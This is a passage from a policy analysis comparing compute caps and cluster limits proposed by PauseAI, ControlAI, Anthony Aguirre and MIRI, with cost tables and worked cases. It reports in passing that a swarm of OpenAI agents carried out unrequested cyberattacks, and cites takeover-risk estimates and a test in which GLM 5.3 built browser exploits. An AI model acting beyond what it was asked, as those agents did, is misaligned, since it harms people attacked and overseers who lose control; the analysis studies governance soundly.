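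Another objection, from Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that nothing in the research literature shows that models above 10^26 FLOP are particularly likely to be catastrophic. Nobody has shown this for 10^24 or 10^27 either, so the objection applies to any cap. Supporters have a weaker answer to this point. They can reply only that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low, which depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

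### Compute as a filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds also reject a ban at a fixed figure. Heim would use a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny, to give the government visibility and the ability to act if a model turns out to pose a serious risk to society. In a longer paper later in 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute alone should not determine which precautions a developer must take.

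Erben and colleagues set out how the notices might work. The developer would send the first one three to four weeks before training, once it had decided how much compute to use. It would send more detail when training ended and again when the model was final. Regulators would review the threshold twice a year.

Those reviews could raise or lower the figure. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if they had too few staff to examine every model above the threshold, or if society had learned to defend itself against models of a given ability. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, partly because the lower figure would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk. A staff shortage is a much weaker reason to raise a hard cap, since regulators don't have to evaluate models that the law forbids.

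Supporters of caps object that a filter acts too late. Erben and colleagues concede that the first notice may not help much in judging risk, because the model doesn't exist yet. The tests that matter come after training, which MIRI thinks may be too late to contain a dangerous model. To prevent such a model from being built, a government has to rely on something it can check before training, such as the planned compute.

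The case for a filter is therefore strongest against a cap used alone. It barely applies to ControlAI's licence at 10^25 FLOP, where compute determines only who must apply. The main disagreement is over the compute level at which further evidence stops mattering, which is 10^27 FLOP for ControlAI and Aguirre and 10^24 FLOP for MIRI.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A regulator could also let the threshold move automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest run then grew four- or fivefold a year, the threshold would reach around 10^27 two years later, the level at which ControlAI and Aguirre would ban training.

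As more developers can afford large runs, an absolute threshold covers more models each year. A relative threshold continues to cover only the few models closest to the frontier, which suits an agency with a fixed number of staff. But it can also exempt a previously covered model that hasn't changed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then completes a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the first model falls below it, though it is as dangerous as before.

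A relative threshold makes a poor hard cap. Let L be the largest run so far, and suppose the law forbids anything above k × L. If k is 1 or less, nobody can legally set a new record, so L never changes and the rule becomes an ordinary fixed cap. If k is greater than 1, every run at the limit raises the limit, and after n such runs the largest run has reached:

k^n × L

With k = 2 and a starting point of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the tenth such run would use about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The rule limits the size of each step but not the total compute a run can eventually reach. It could still slow developers down if it also set a minimum time between steps. One doubling a year, for example, would be well below the growth rate Erben and colleagues report.

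A relative threshold, which rises with the industry, defeats the purpose of a cap for anyone who thinks the next generation of models might be catastrophic. It also depends on knowing the size of the largest training run, which companies often keep secret. A relative threshold is a good way to choose models for inspection, but it can't replace a fixed cap.

### Rules for companies instead of models

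Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would drop FLOP as the trigger. They want the law to cover large AI developers, which it could identify by their annual spending on computing or on AI research and development. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one.

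One argument against a fixed number is that training compute is becoming harder to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts. It would also have to address AI research done by AI. A developer might use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether to regulate the second model like the first, and whether the answer changes if people did half the research. American states might decide differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state and exempt in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them just under the threshold.

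A rule for companies avoids most of these questions. It can also cover conduct that has little to do with any single model, such as how a company guards its unpublished algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, and a legislature could require anything from disclosure to much tougher measures. California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches by setting thresholds for both compute and revenue.

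Company rules would work badly as a substitute for a ban, because a ban has to bind everyone. At the chip price Heim assumed in 2024 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, costs about $1.3 million. If the law covered only companies that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, a company just below that threshold could train a model with nearly 8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80 times MIRI's limit. A spending threshold also goes out of date, because the same money buys more computation every year.

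The difficulty of defining training compute affects every rule that counts it, including a hard cap. It matters most for runs close to the limit, since a run planned at ten times the permitted amount would exceed it however failed runs are counted. Limits on cluster size largely avoid the problem, because an inspector can count chips without knowing which calculations were training.

### Pacing without a FLOP cap

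Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes to slow AI development without capping training compute. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models can teach them much about this. By September 2026, AI was also doing more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

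Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers that a qualified agency block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train. It goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which called for government power to block the deployment of dangerous models.

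The law would also require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports. Safety and security work is exempt from Anthropic's wait, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

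The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models to become extremely capable. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for, if companies couldn't make up the time elsewhere.

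The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, suggests a longer wait of about nine months. Another of its options limits how a company divides its computing power. At least 70% would go to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This slows development without setting a ceiling. A company with a million H100s could still use its 5% to train a model with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in four months at 40% utilisation.

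The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, if governments could run such a system well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might require it to stay below 1% a month. That limit is very permissive, since three companies at 1% a month would together run a 42% risk over 18 months if the risks were independent. The AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about the real risks and gives the figure only as an illustration. In its example, the assessors estimate a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and about 40% under the limit with the United States still ahead of China.

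Several of these measures would work alongside a cap. A FLOP limit does not stop a company from using a permitted model to speed up its research, which the waiting period restricts. Amodei also opposes pausing in principle, because people would lose the benefits of AI and authoritarian states might build it first. That argument applies to any cap low enough to halt progress, although an international cap that China also obeyed would answer part of it.

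Supporters of a cap can reply that a capability threshold delays the decision until late. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. Regulators could test partly trained models and leave a safety margin, but they would still rely on tests of a system that might already be dangerous.

Pacing rules also require more trust in the people who apply them. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that cheating on a compute rule is easier to detect because such rules are more clear-cut. It expects the United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors than the American government would to choose its own. Chips are easier for rival governments to control, because leading AI work needs large numbers of them from a very specific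 supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers this a significant source of leverage.

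## Whether the numbers agree

The four plans agree only about the largest training runs. Each would forbid runs above 10^27 FLOP, subject to its own exceptions. PauseAI's ban starts at 10^25 FLOP and MIRI's at 10^24. The table uses PauseAI's text of February 2025 and takes ControlAI's two bans from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| | PauseAI | ControlAI | Aguirre (Future of Life Institute) | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
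| Authority first involved | approval above a set size, such as 1 billion parameters | licence above 10^25 FLOP | report above 10^25 FLOP | approval above 10^22 FLOP |
| Training prohibited | above 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or an expected MMLU score of 86% | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training limit | not specified | none in FLOP; application licence for modified models | counts towards the total | 10^23 FLOP |
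| Lower speed limit | none | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s | report above 10^18 FLOP/s | registration above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Upper speed limit | none | prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s | prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s | none |
| What the total covers | one model | the training of one model | everything behind an output | one training run |
| What the speed covers | – | a cluster or data centre | a running system; separate chip controls cover clusters | chips in one place or on one network |
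| Who may change the limits | agency may allow exceptions | AI Safety Board | international agency, with its member states | head of the technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the lower thresholds in ControlAI's and Aguirre's plans as licensing thresholds, and the one in MIRI's plan as a monitoring threshold. This is misleading for Aguirre and MIRI. Aguirre asks only for a report at 10^25 FLOP, while MIRI's treaty requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at 10^22 FLOP.

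Scher and colleagues say they meant MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the treaty. But they define post-training as any training run after a model's first one, so the limit, read literally, would also apply to further training of new models.

The plans agree more on methods than on numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including those of ControlAI, Aguirre and MIRI, and found that most were slight variants of the same approaches. Only four of the eight give a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, also recommends a threshold, but as the point at which rigorous oversight would begin.

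### Speeds in H100-equivalents

Dividing each speed limit by the H100's 16-bit rating of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s gives the equivalent number of chips. The costs below use Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and exclude buildings and networking. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 chips draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each.

| Speed limit | H100-equivalents | Cost of chips | Power |
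|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, registration | 16 | $500,000 | 16 kilowatts |
| ControlAI, licence (10^17 FLOP/s) | about 100 | $3.2 million | 0.1 megawatts |
| Aguirre, reporting (10^18 FLOP/s) | about 1,000 | $32 million | 1 megawatt |
| ControlAI, ban (10^19 FLOP/s) | about 10,000 | $320 million | 10 megawatts |
| Aguirre, ban (10^20 FLOP/s) | about 100,000 | $3.2 billion | 100 megawatts |

Rating the chips in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips and the cost for every limit except MIRI's.

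### How far apart the plans are

The hard caps differ by up to a factor of 1,000. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so at the same prices a run at ControlAI's and Aguirre's cap would cost about a billion dollars.

MIRI's treaty would also prohibit a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the developer would not need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator or have to report the run's total under Aguirre's plan. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, MIRI and PauseAI would both forbid the run, ControlAI would require a licence and Aguirre would require a report.

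A training run below the FLOP thresholds can still break other rules. ControlAI would apply its bans on dangerous capabilities to models of any size, and Aguirre's risk tiers would require approval before anyone trained a small model that was autonomous, general and expert-level. The plans therefore disagree most about models that seem harmless, which MIRI would forbid at 5 × 10^24 FLOP because of their training compute alone.

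The plans are closer on the smallest cluster they would supervise. Those thresholds range from 16 chips to about 1,000, a factor of 63. A supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a limit of eight chips, which would double that factor.

MIRI has the strictest limit on training, but ControlAI is stricter on the largest data centres. ControlAI would prohibit any cluster above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, while MIRI sets no maximum size for a registered data centre, provided that inspectors can verify what its chips are doing. A company using a cluster of 50,000 H100s to answer questions from separate customers could continue under MIRI's treaty, but would have to divide the cluster or switch off most of it under ControlAI's plan.

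### Dividing the totals by the speeds

Each plan's limit on total compute should be consistent with its limit on computing speed. Hardware running at the speed limit would reach the total in 3.2 years under both of ControlAI's pairs of limits and in 116 days under both of Aguirre's. MIRI's 16 chips would take two years to reach its 10^24 FLOP ban.

MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, while the other two calculations are based on 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. An H100 does the same number of operations per second in both cases, so these times are comparable.

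The pairs do different jobs, however. MIRI's two years is the time an unregistered cluster would need to reach a prohibited total. ControlAI's 3.2 years is either the time an unlicensed cluster would need to reach the licensing threshold or the time the largest legal cluster would need to reach the ban. A fairer comparison starts with the largest cluster that each plan leaves unsupervised:

| Plan | Largest unsupervised cluster | Time to the first FLOP threshold | Time to the FLOP ban |
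|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| ControlAI | about 100 H100s | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 H100s | 116 days | 32 years |

By this measure MIRI has the smallest margin, because its ban threshold is so low, but its unsupervised clusters could also do the least training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. ControlAI's 100 could perform 1.3 × 10^24, and Aguirre's 1,000 about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than twelve times the total that MIRI would prohibit.

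A government therefore couldn't safely take the ban from one plan and the cluster limit from another. If it combined MIRI's ban with Aguirre's cluster threshold, the owner of an unsupervised cluster could reach the banned amount of training compute by running the cluster at full speed for 12 days.

The calculation also shows the purpose of each speed limit. MIRI's registration threshold is meant to stop people from secretly doing banned training. Once a cluster is registered, its size matters less because inspectors can monitor the work. ControlAI's licensing threshold is likewise meant to stop people from secretly doing training that needs a licence. Its ban on fast clusters keeps the breakout time long even for chips the regulator already knows about.

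Aguirre's 116 days would not delay training in this way, because his upper speed limit applies only to running systems. To prevent a prohibited training run, he relies on the chip permissions in *Keep the Future Human*, which start at 10^18 FLOP/s, even though the matching threshold of 10^25 FLOP requires only registration.

The 116 days may instead limit how long a system can work by itself. Aguirre proposes a cap on all the compute behind an output, both to train the system and to run it. A model that took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train and then worked on a single problem at the maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would use up the remaining 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. A model that took very little compute to train could work for almost 116 days.

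Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the count includes earlier AI outputs that fed into the current one, but stops where a person has significantly changed the input. A system could therefore keep working if people regularly stepped in to redirect it. This would make the two caps a limit on long, fast, unsupervised work, which fits Aguirre's worry that people could not keep up with such a system. However, his table of risk tiers describes the 10^27 FLOP limit as a training limit. On that reading, a system could run at the maximum speed indefinitely.

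### Equal figures, different rules

ControlAI and Aguirre both use 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, but they don't count the same thing. ControlAI's licence is for developers who want to train a model above the threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe its ban as a limit on total training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten put post-training in a separate category, which ControlAI would regulate through the application licence. ControlAI therefore seems to count the compute used to train the model itself. Its brief doesn't mention the compute used to prepare data or to train other models that contributed to the result.

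Aguirre counts all of these. Suppose a company trains one model with 6 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train another with 5 × 10^26. ControlAI's regulator could license both runs, because each is below 10^27. Aguirre would count 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for the second model and prohibit it.

Aguirre's definition is narrower than MIRI's in one respect. If a developer trains several trial models and a person discards all but one, Aguirre leaves the discarded trials out of the total. Some of those trials would count under MIRI's treaty, which defines a training run to include large searches for the best training settings if they update a model's parameters. But MIRI's limit applies to each run, whereas Aguirre's covers a model's whole history.

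The speed limits are even harder to compare. Aguirre's ban starts at ten times ControlAI's limit, but the practical difference could be much larger for a chatbot company, because Aguirre's definition measures unrelated conversations separately. The company could run a data centre far above ControlAI's limit without approaching Aguirre's.

The plans also define a cluster differently. If one building held 2,000 H100s in separate servers without a fast network between them, ControlAI would require a licence because the data centre exceeds 10^17 FLOP/s, and MIRI would require registration because the chips are in the same place. Aguirre's chip controls might not apply, even though 2,000 chips is twice his numerical threshold, because they cover only clusters with high-speed connections.

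### Why the figures differ

The plans' dates explain very little of the difference between their caps. PauseAI published its revised limit of 10^25 FLOP in February 2025, and Aguirre's essay proposed 10^27 the following month. MIRI's treaty appeared eight months after that, with a cap a thousandth of Aguirre's. At the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, eight months would justify only roughly halving a cap.

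The groups' own figures have also changed a lot without any obvious change in purpose. ControlAI's leader proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP in 2023, the same threshold MIRI proposed for its ban two years later. Aguirre (2023) argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI in *Close the Gates*, an earlier version of his essay. He kept that aim while raising his cap tenfold between the 2024 and 2025 versions.

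Different aims explain more of the gap, although a stricter goal doesn't always come with a lower cap. PauseAI's cap is ten times MIRI's, even though PauseAI wants to stop progress at about the level of GPT-4 and MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence. The length of the pause doesn't explain the figures either. ControlAI wants to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, but its cap is as high as Aguirre's.

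MIRI and Aguirre differ more in what they expect a cap to prevent. Scher and colleagues, writing for MIRI, want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might quickly create superintelligence. Aguirre wants his cap to prevent superintelligence and leaves AGI mainly to other rules. If he wanted the cap to stop AGI too, his argument would support a figure closer to MIRI's.

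ControlAI also relies on more than its FLOP limits, because it wants countries to ban superintelligence outright. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* distinguishes superintelligence from its "precursors", the equipment, techniques and resources needed to build it, which ControlAI thinks also have other uses. This helps to explain why ControlAI would license a large training run that MIRI would forbid. A high FLOP cap is less risky if a regulator can reliably enforce the separate ban, which would require it to recognise a dangerous system in time.

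MIRI's treaty would ban research into better algorithms, so the models that can be trained with a given amount of compute should improve more slowly than under the other plans. Taken alone, that would justify a higher cap, but MIRI chose a low one out of caution. Its inspections of small clusters make the low cap more practical to enforce, though they aren't evidence that training above 10^24 FLOP is dangerous.

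Much of the thousandfold gap comes from the models that each plan took as a reference point. MIRI set its ban at roughly a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, while Aguirre set his above the largest training run anyone had done. Taking the largest runs of late 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as Aguirre's reference point, the gap divides as follows:

10^27 / 10^24 ≈ 2 × 170 × 3

Aguirre's cap is 2 times the compute of the largest run, while MIRI's is a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. These reference points differ by a factor of 170 because Aguirre used the most compute anyone had spent on a run, while MIRI looked for how little compute could produce a model near the frontier. MIRI's reference point makes more sense for a cap meant to limit capability, because a developer who copies the most efficient methods will get the most out of whatever the law allows. Aguirre's makes it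 easier to introduce a cap without banning existing products.

None of this explains the figures of ControlAI and PauseAI, and neither group shows how it arrived at them. ControlAI's FLOP thresholds match Aguirre's, which could reflect a shared judgement, borrowing or a preference for round powers of ten. The tenfold difference between their speed limits is also unexplained.

The advocates treat some of these plans as compatible. Scher and colleagues list Aguirre's essay among proposals that, like theirs, would prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, but his essay appeared a month before the revision that ControlAI's current limits come from, so he doesn't necessarily endorse those limits.

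## What each threshold would permit and forbid

Applying the four plans to real models requires knowing how much compute was used to train them, which the leading companies no longer publish. Most of the available figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that Epoch's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

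When a developer has disclosed the size of a model and its training data, Epoch AI can use the short formula. When it has disclosed neither, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Such estimates can sort most models by power of ten, but a regulator could not use them to decide a case near a threshold.

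The next table assumes a developer asks to train each model from scratch today. It covers the plans' compute limits and PauseAI's conditions on parameters and MMLU scores, but not the other rules on capabilities.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | PauseAI | ControlAI | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | approval | no training licence | no report | approval |
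| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 | approval | no training licence | no report | prohibited |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | prohibited | no training licence | no report | prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | prohibited | no training licence | no report | prohibited |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 6.8 × 10^24 | prohibited | no training licence | no report | prohibited |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | prohibited | licence | report | prohibited |
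| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | prohibited | licence | report | prohibited |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9 × 10^26 | prohibited | licence | report | prohibited |

The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra come from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian translation of a New York Times article. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. It uses 40 billion parameters at a time, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training.

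MIRI's limit would stop a developer from repeating the training run for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, even with the methods of 2022. The three open-weight models in the table, DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120B and GLM-5, each took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to train. Under ControlAI's and Aguirre's compute thresholds, a developer could train them without asking permission or notifying anyone. PauseAI's proposal would stop them only through its MMLU condition.

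### Has any model passed 10^27?

No published estimate puts a model above 10^27 FLOP, but the largest estimate is so close that a developer may already have passed that threshold. Bhatia puts GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 FLOP, and at more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP used to train OpenAI's first GPT model, which works out to at least 9 × 10^26. If the true figure is just over 11% higher than 9 × 10^26, Astra is above the threshold. According to Parekh, the newspaper's numbers are based on Epoch AI's estimates, but Epoch AI's own summary still names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

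Other recent models may have used more training compute. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude estimate of its compute. The hardware for larger training runs exists. The largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in six weeks.

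The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model using at least 10^27 operations before June 2027. It will resolve the question using developers' statements or, if those are unavailable, Epoch AI's estimates. A government enforcing a ban at that level would need more reliable evidence, such as company records it has the right to inspect.

Aguirre chose 10^27 because it exceeded every existing model. The largest at the time was Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at about 4.6 × 10^26, so his cap left room for a model about twice as large. That room has since shrunk to roughly a tenth, if any is left, so a government that adopted his cap today could not be sure that it affected only future models.

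### What a run at each threshold costs

The costs below assume 90 days of training in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and a rental price of $2 per H100-hour. At $3 an hour, each run would cost 50% more. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve both the number of chips needed and the cost.

| Training compute | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of chip time | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
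| 10^22 FLOP | 3 or 4 | $14,000 | a determined hobbyist, or any university laboratory |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 33 | $140,000 | a university group with a good grant, or a small start-up |
| 10^24 FLOP | about 325 | $1.4 million | a start-up with investors, or a large university project |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,250 | $14 million | a well-funded start-up |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,500 | $140 million | a large laboratory, or one of the richest start-ups |
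| 10^27 FLOP | about 325,000 | $1.4 billion | a handful of the largest laboratories |

A developer also has to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs, so the total cost of a new model is higher. A smaller organisation could use fewer chips for longer, but it would still have to buy the same number of chip-hours. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because rivals can start later, with better chips and methods, and still finish first.

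For the largest companies, most of these sums are small. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a seventh of that, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about what the company spent every three hours. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have room for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If the whole site were used to train one model, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in under a week.

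### Four cases

The plans treat four ordinary kinds of project very differently.

| Project | PauseAI | ControlAI | Aguirre | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University trains a small language model (5.4 × 10^21 FLOP) | approval | no training licence | nothing before training | unrestricted |
| Company adds heavy reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3 (8 × 10^23 FLOP) | probably prohibited | application licence, probably with a full review | registration, or approval of a safety plan | prohibited |
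| Start-up trains a protein model for medicine (1.1 × 10^24 FLOP) | approval | application licence | nothing before training | prohibited unless exempt |
| Laboratory trains a new frontier model (3 × 10^27 FLOP) | prohibited | prohibited | prohibited | prohibited |

The university's model has 3 billion parameters and trains on 300 billion tokens. Sixteen H100s could train it in ten days for about $7,600. MIRI's proposal, which has the lowest cap of the four, would not restrict this project, because the run is below 10^22 FLOP and 16 chips is the largest cluster that needs no registration. PauseAI would require approval if its example threshold of 1 billion parameters became law. If the university's cluster had more than about 100 H100s, ControlAI would require a licence for it, whatever the researchers used it for.

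If the researchers doubled both the parameters and the tokens, the run would take 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $30,000. MIRI's rules would then require them to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The second project, which uses reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. A company that wanted a better reasoning model could start from DeepSeek-V3 and use 8 × 10^23 FLOP for this training, about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute. This would take 260 H100s 90 days at 40% utilisation and cost about $1.1 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, since chips tend to run less efficiently while a model is generating its attempts.

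MIRI's plan would forbid the project because it uses eight times the compute allowed for post-training an older model. With approval, the company could still do an eighth of the work. ControlAI's plan would require an application licence for the product but no training licence. The project aims to make the model more capable, so automatic approval seems unlikely. Aguirre's total includes the original training and comes to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below his reporting threshold. His risk tiers would still require registration before training, or an approved safety plan if the model could also work on its own.

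It is unclear whether PauseAI's ban covers fine-tuning. If it does, the project is illegal, because DeepSeek-V3 already scores above 86% on MMLU and the company is unlikely to expect its version to score lower.

The leading laboratories have also relied on post-training. Epoch AI believes OpenAI made GPT-5 by doing as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, and so used less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5. A plan that counts only the first large training run would therefore miss much of the training that made GPT-5 a better model.

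ESM3, a protein-design model that the American start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, is a real example of the third project. It has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 7% over MIRI's cap. Its developers could apply for the exemption that MIRI suggests for medical technology. But a model that helps to design medicines might also help to design toxins, which is presumably why President Biden's 2023 order was stricter about biology. Inspectors deciding on an exemption would have to weigh that danger, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

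The higher thresholds would hardly affect medical models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none publicly disclosed. The only specialised models on its list are video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3), and it calls their inclusion speculative.

A self-driving system would probably face more rules under Aguirre's plan than the protein model, even if it took far less compute. The appendixes to Keep the Future Human list autonomous vehicles as strong in autonomy but not in generality. A car that drives as well as an expert would also be strong in intelligence, so its developer would have to register the system before training and submit a safety case and independent audits before selling it. The protein model, like AlphaFold, would face no requirements before training. MIRI, by contrast, lists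 self-driving vehicles among its possible exemptions.

All four plans forbid the new frontier model, which would take about three times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a threefold increase would be an ordinary next step for a leading laboratory.

The laboratory might instead settle for a model of Astra's size, trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. PauseAI and MIRI would still forbid the run. ControlAI's regulator could license it, but the fastest cluster that ControlAI allows would need seven years to complete it at 40% utilisation, so the laboratory would have to link several clusters. The model would also have to comply with ControlAI's ban on AI that develops other AI. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model leads in software engineering and scores 98% on the hardest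 tier of a test of research-level mathematics. The laboratory would struggle to persuade a regulator that such a model could not help to build its successor.

Based on compute alone, Aguirre would ask only for a report on the compute. But Astra also carries out long computer tasks by itself, so a similar model would probably belong in his tier for autonomous, general, expert-level systems. To release it, the laboratory would need a safety case guaranteeing that it was controllable, aligned with human values and fitted with a kill switch that nobody could remove.

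### Models that already exist

MIRI's proposed treaty would let the strongest current systems keep running. If it took effect today, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic could keep selling Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record in November on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Nobody could legally train a rival to either, because a new model could use at most about 1/900 of Astra's training compute. The treaty would therefore protect the companies already ahead from new competitors for as long as it lasted.

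MIRI's treaty would also let people keep running models they had already downloaded, such as GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

In 2025 MIRI believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the sense relevant to its treaty, but that is now harder to defend. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Heavy use doesn't prove that the agents speed up research much, but a company that kept today's models and a large registered data centre would still have a capable research workforce. MIRI would have to rely on its separate ban on AI research to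 control what that workforce did.

The other three plans say less about older models, but two of them could restrict the strongest ones more. ControlAI's plan requires a licence for every application, presumably including products already on sale, and its bans on dangerous capabilities apply at any amount of compute. Aguirre's tiers set conditions for deployment as well as training, and his appendixes make no exception for existing models. If an audit found that training Astra had taken 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, his plan would take it off the market until governments agreed to raise the cap. MIRI's plan would let OpenAI keep selling it, even though its cap is a thousand times lower.

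PauseAI's three conditions restrict training, so they would not require a finished model to be withdrawn. Its requirement that each deployment be approved might have that effect if the agency applied it to services already running.

### Aguirre's running cap and today's data centres

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to one connected system, not to everything a company runs. The data centre at New Carlisle reaches about 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, almost seven times the cap, but whether it would break the rule depends on how its chips are being used.

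Because unrelated questions count separately, the owner could use the whole site to answer millions of them from chatbot users, and could build ten more sites like it.

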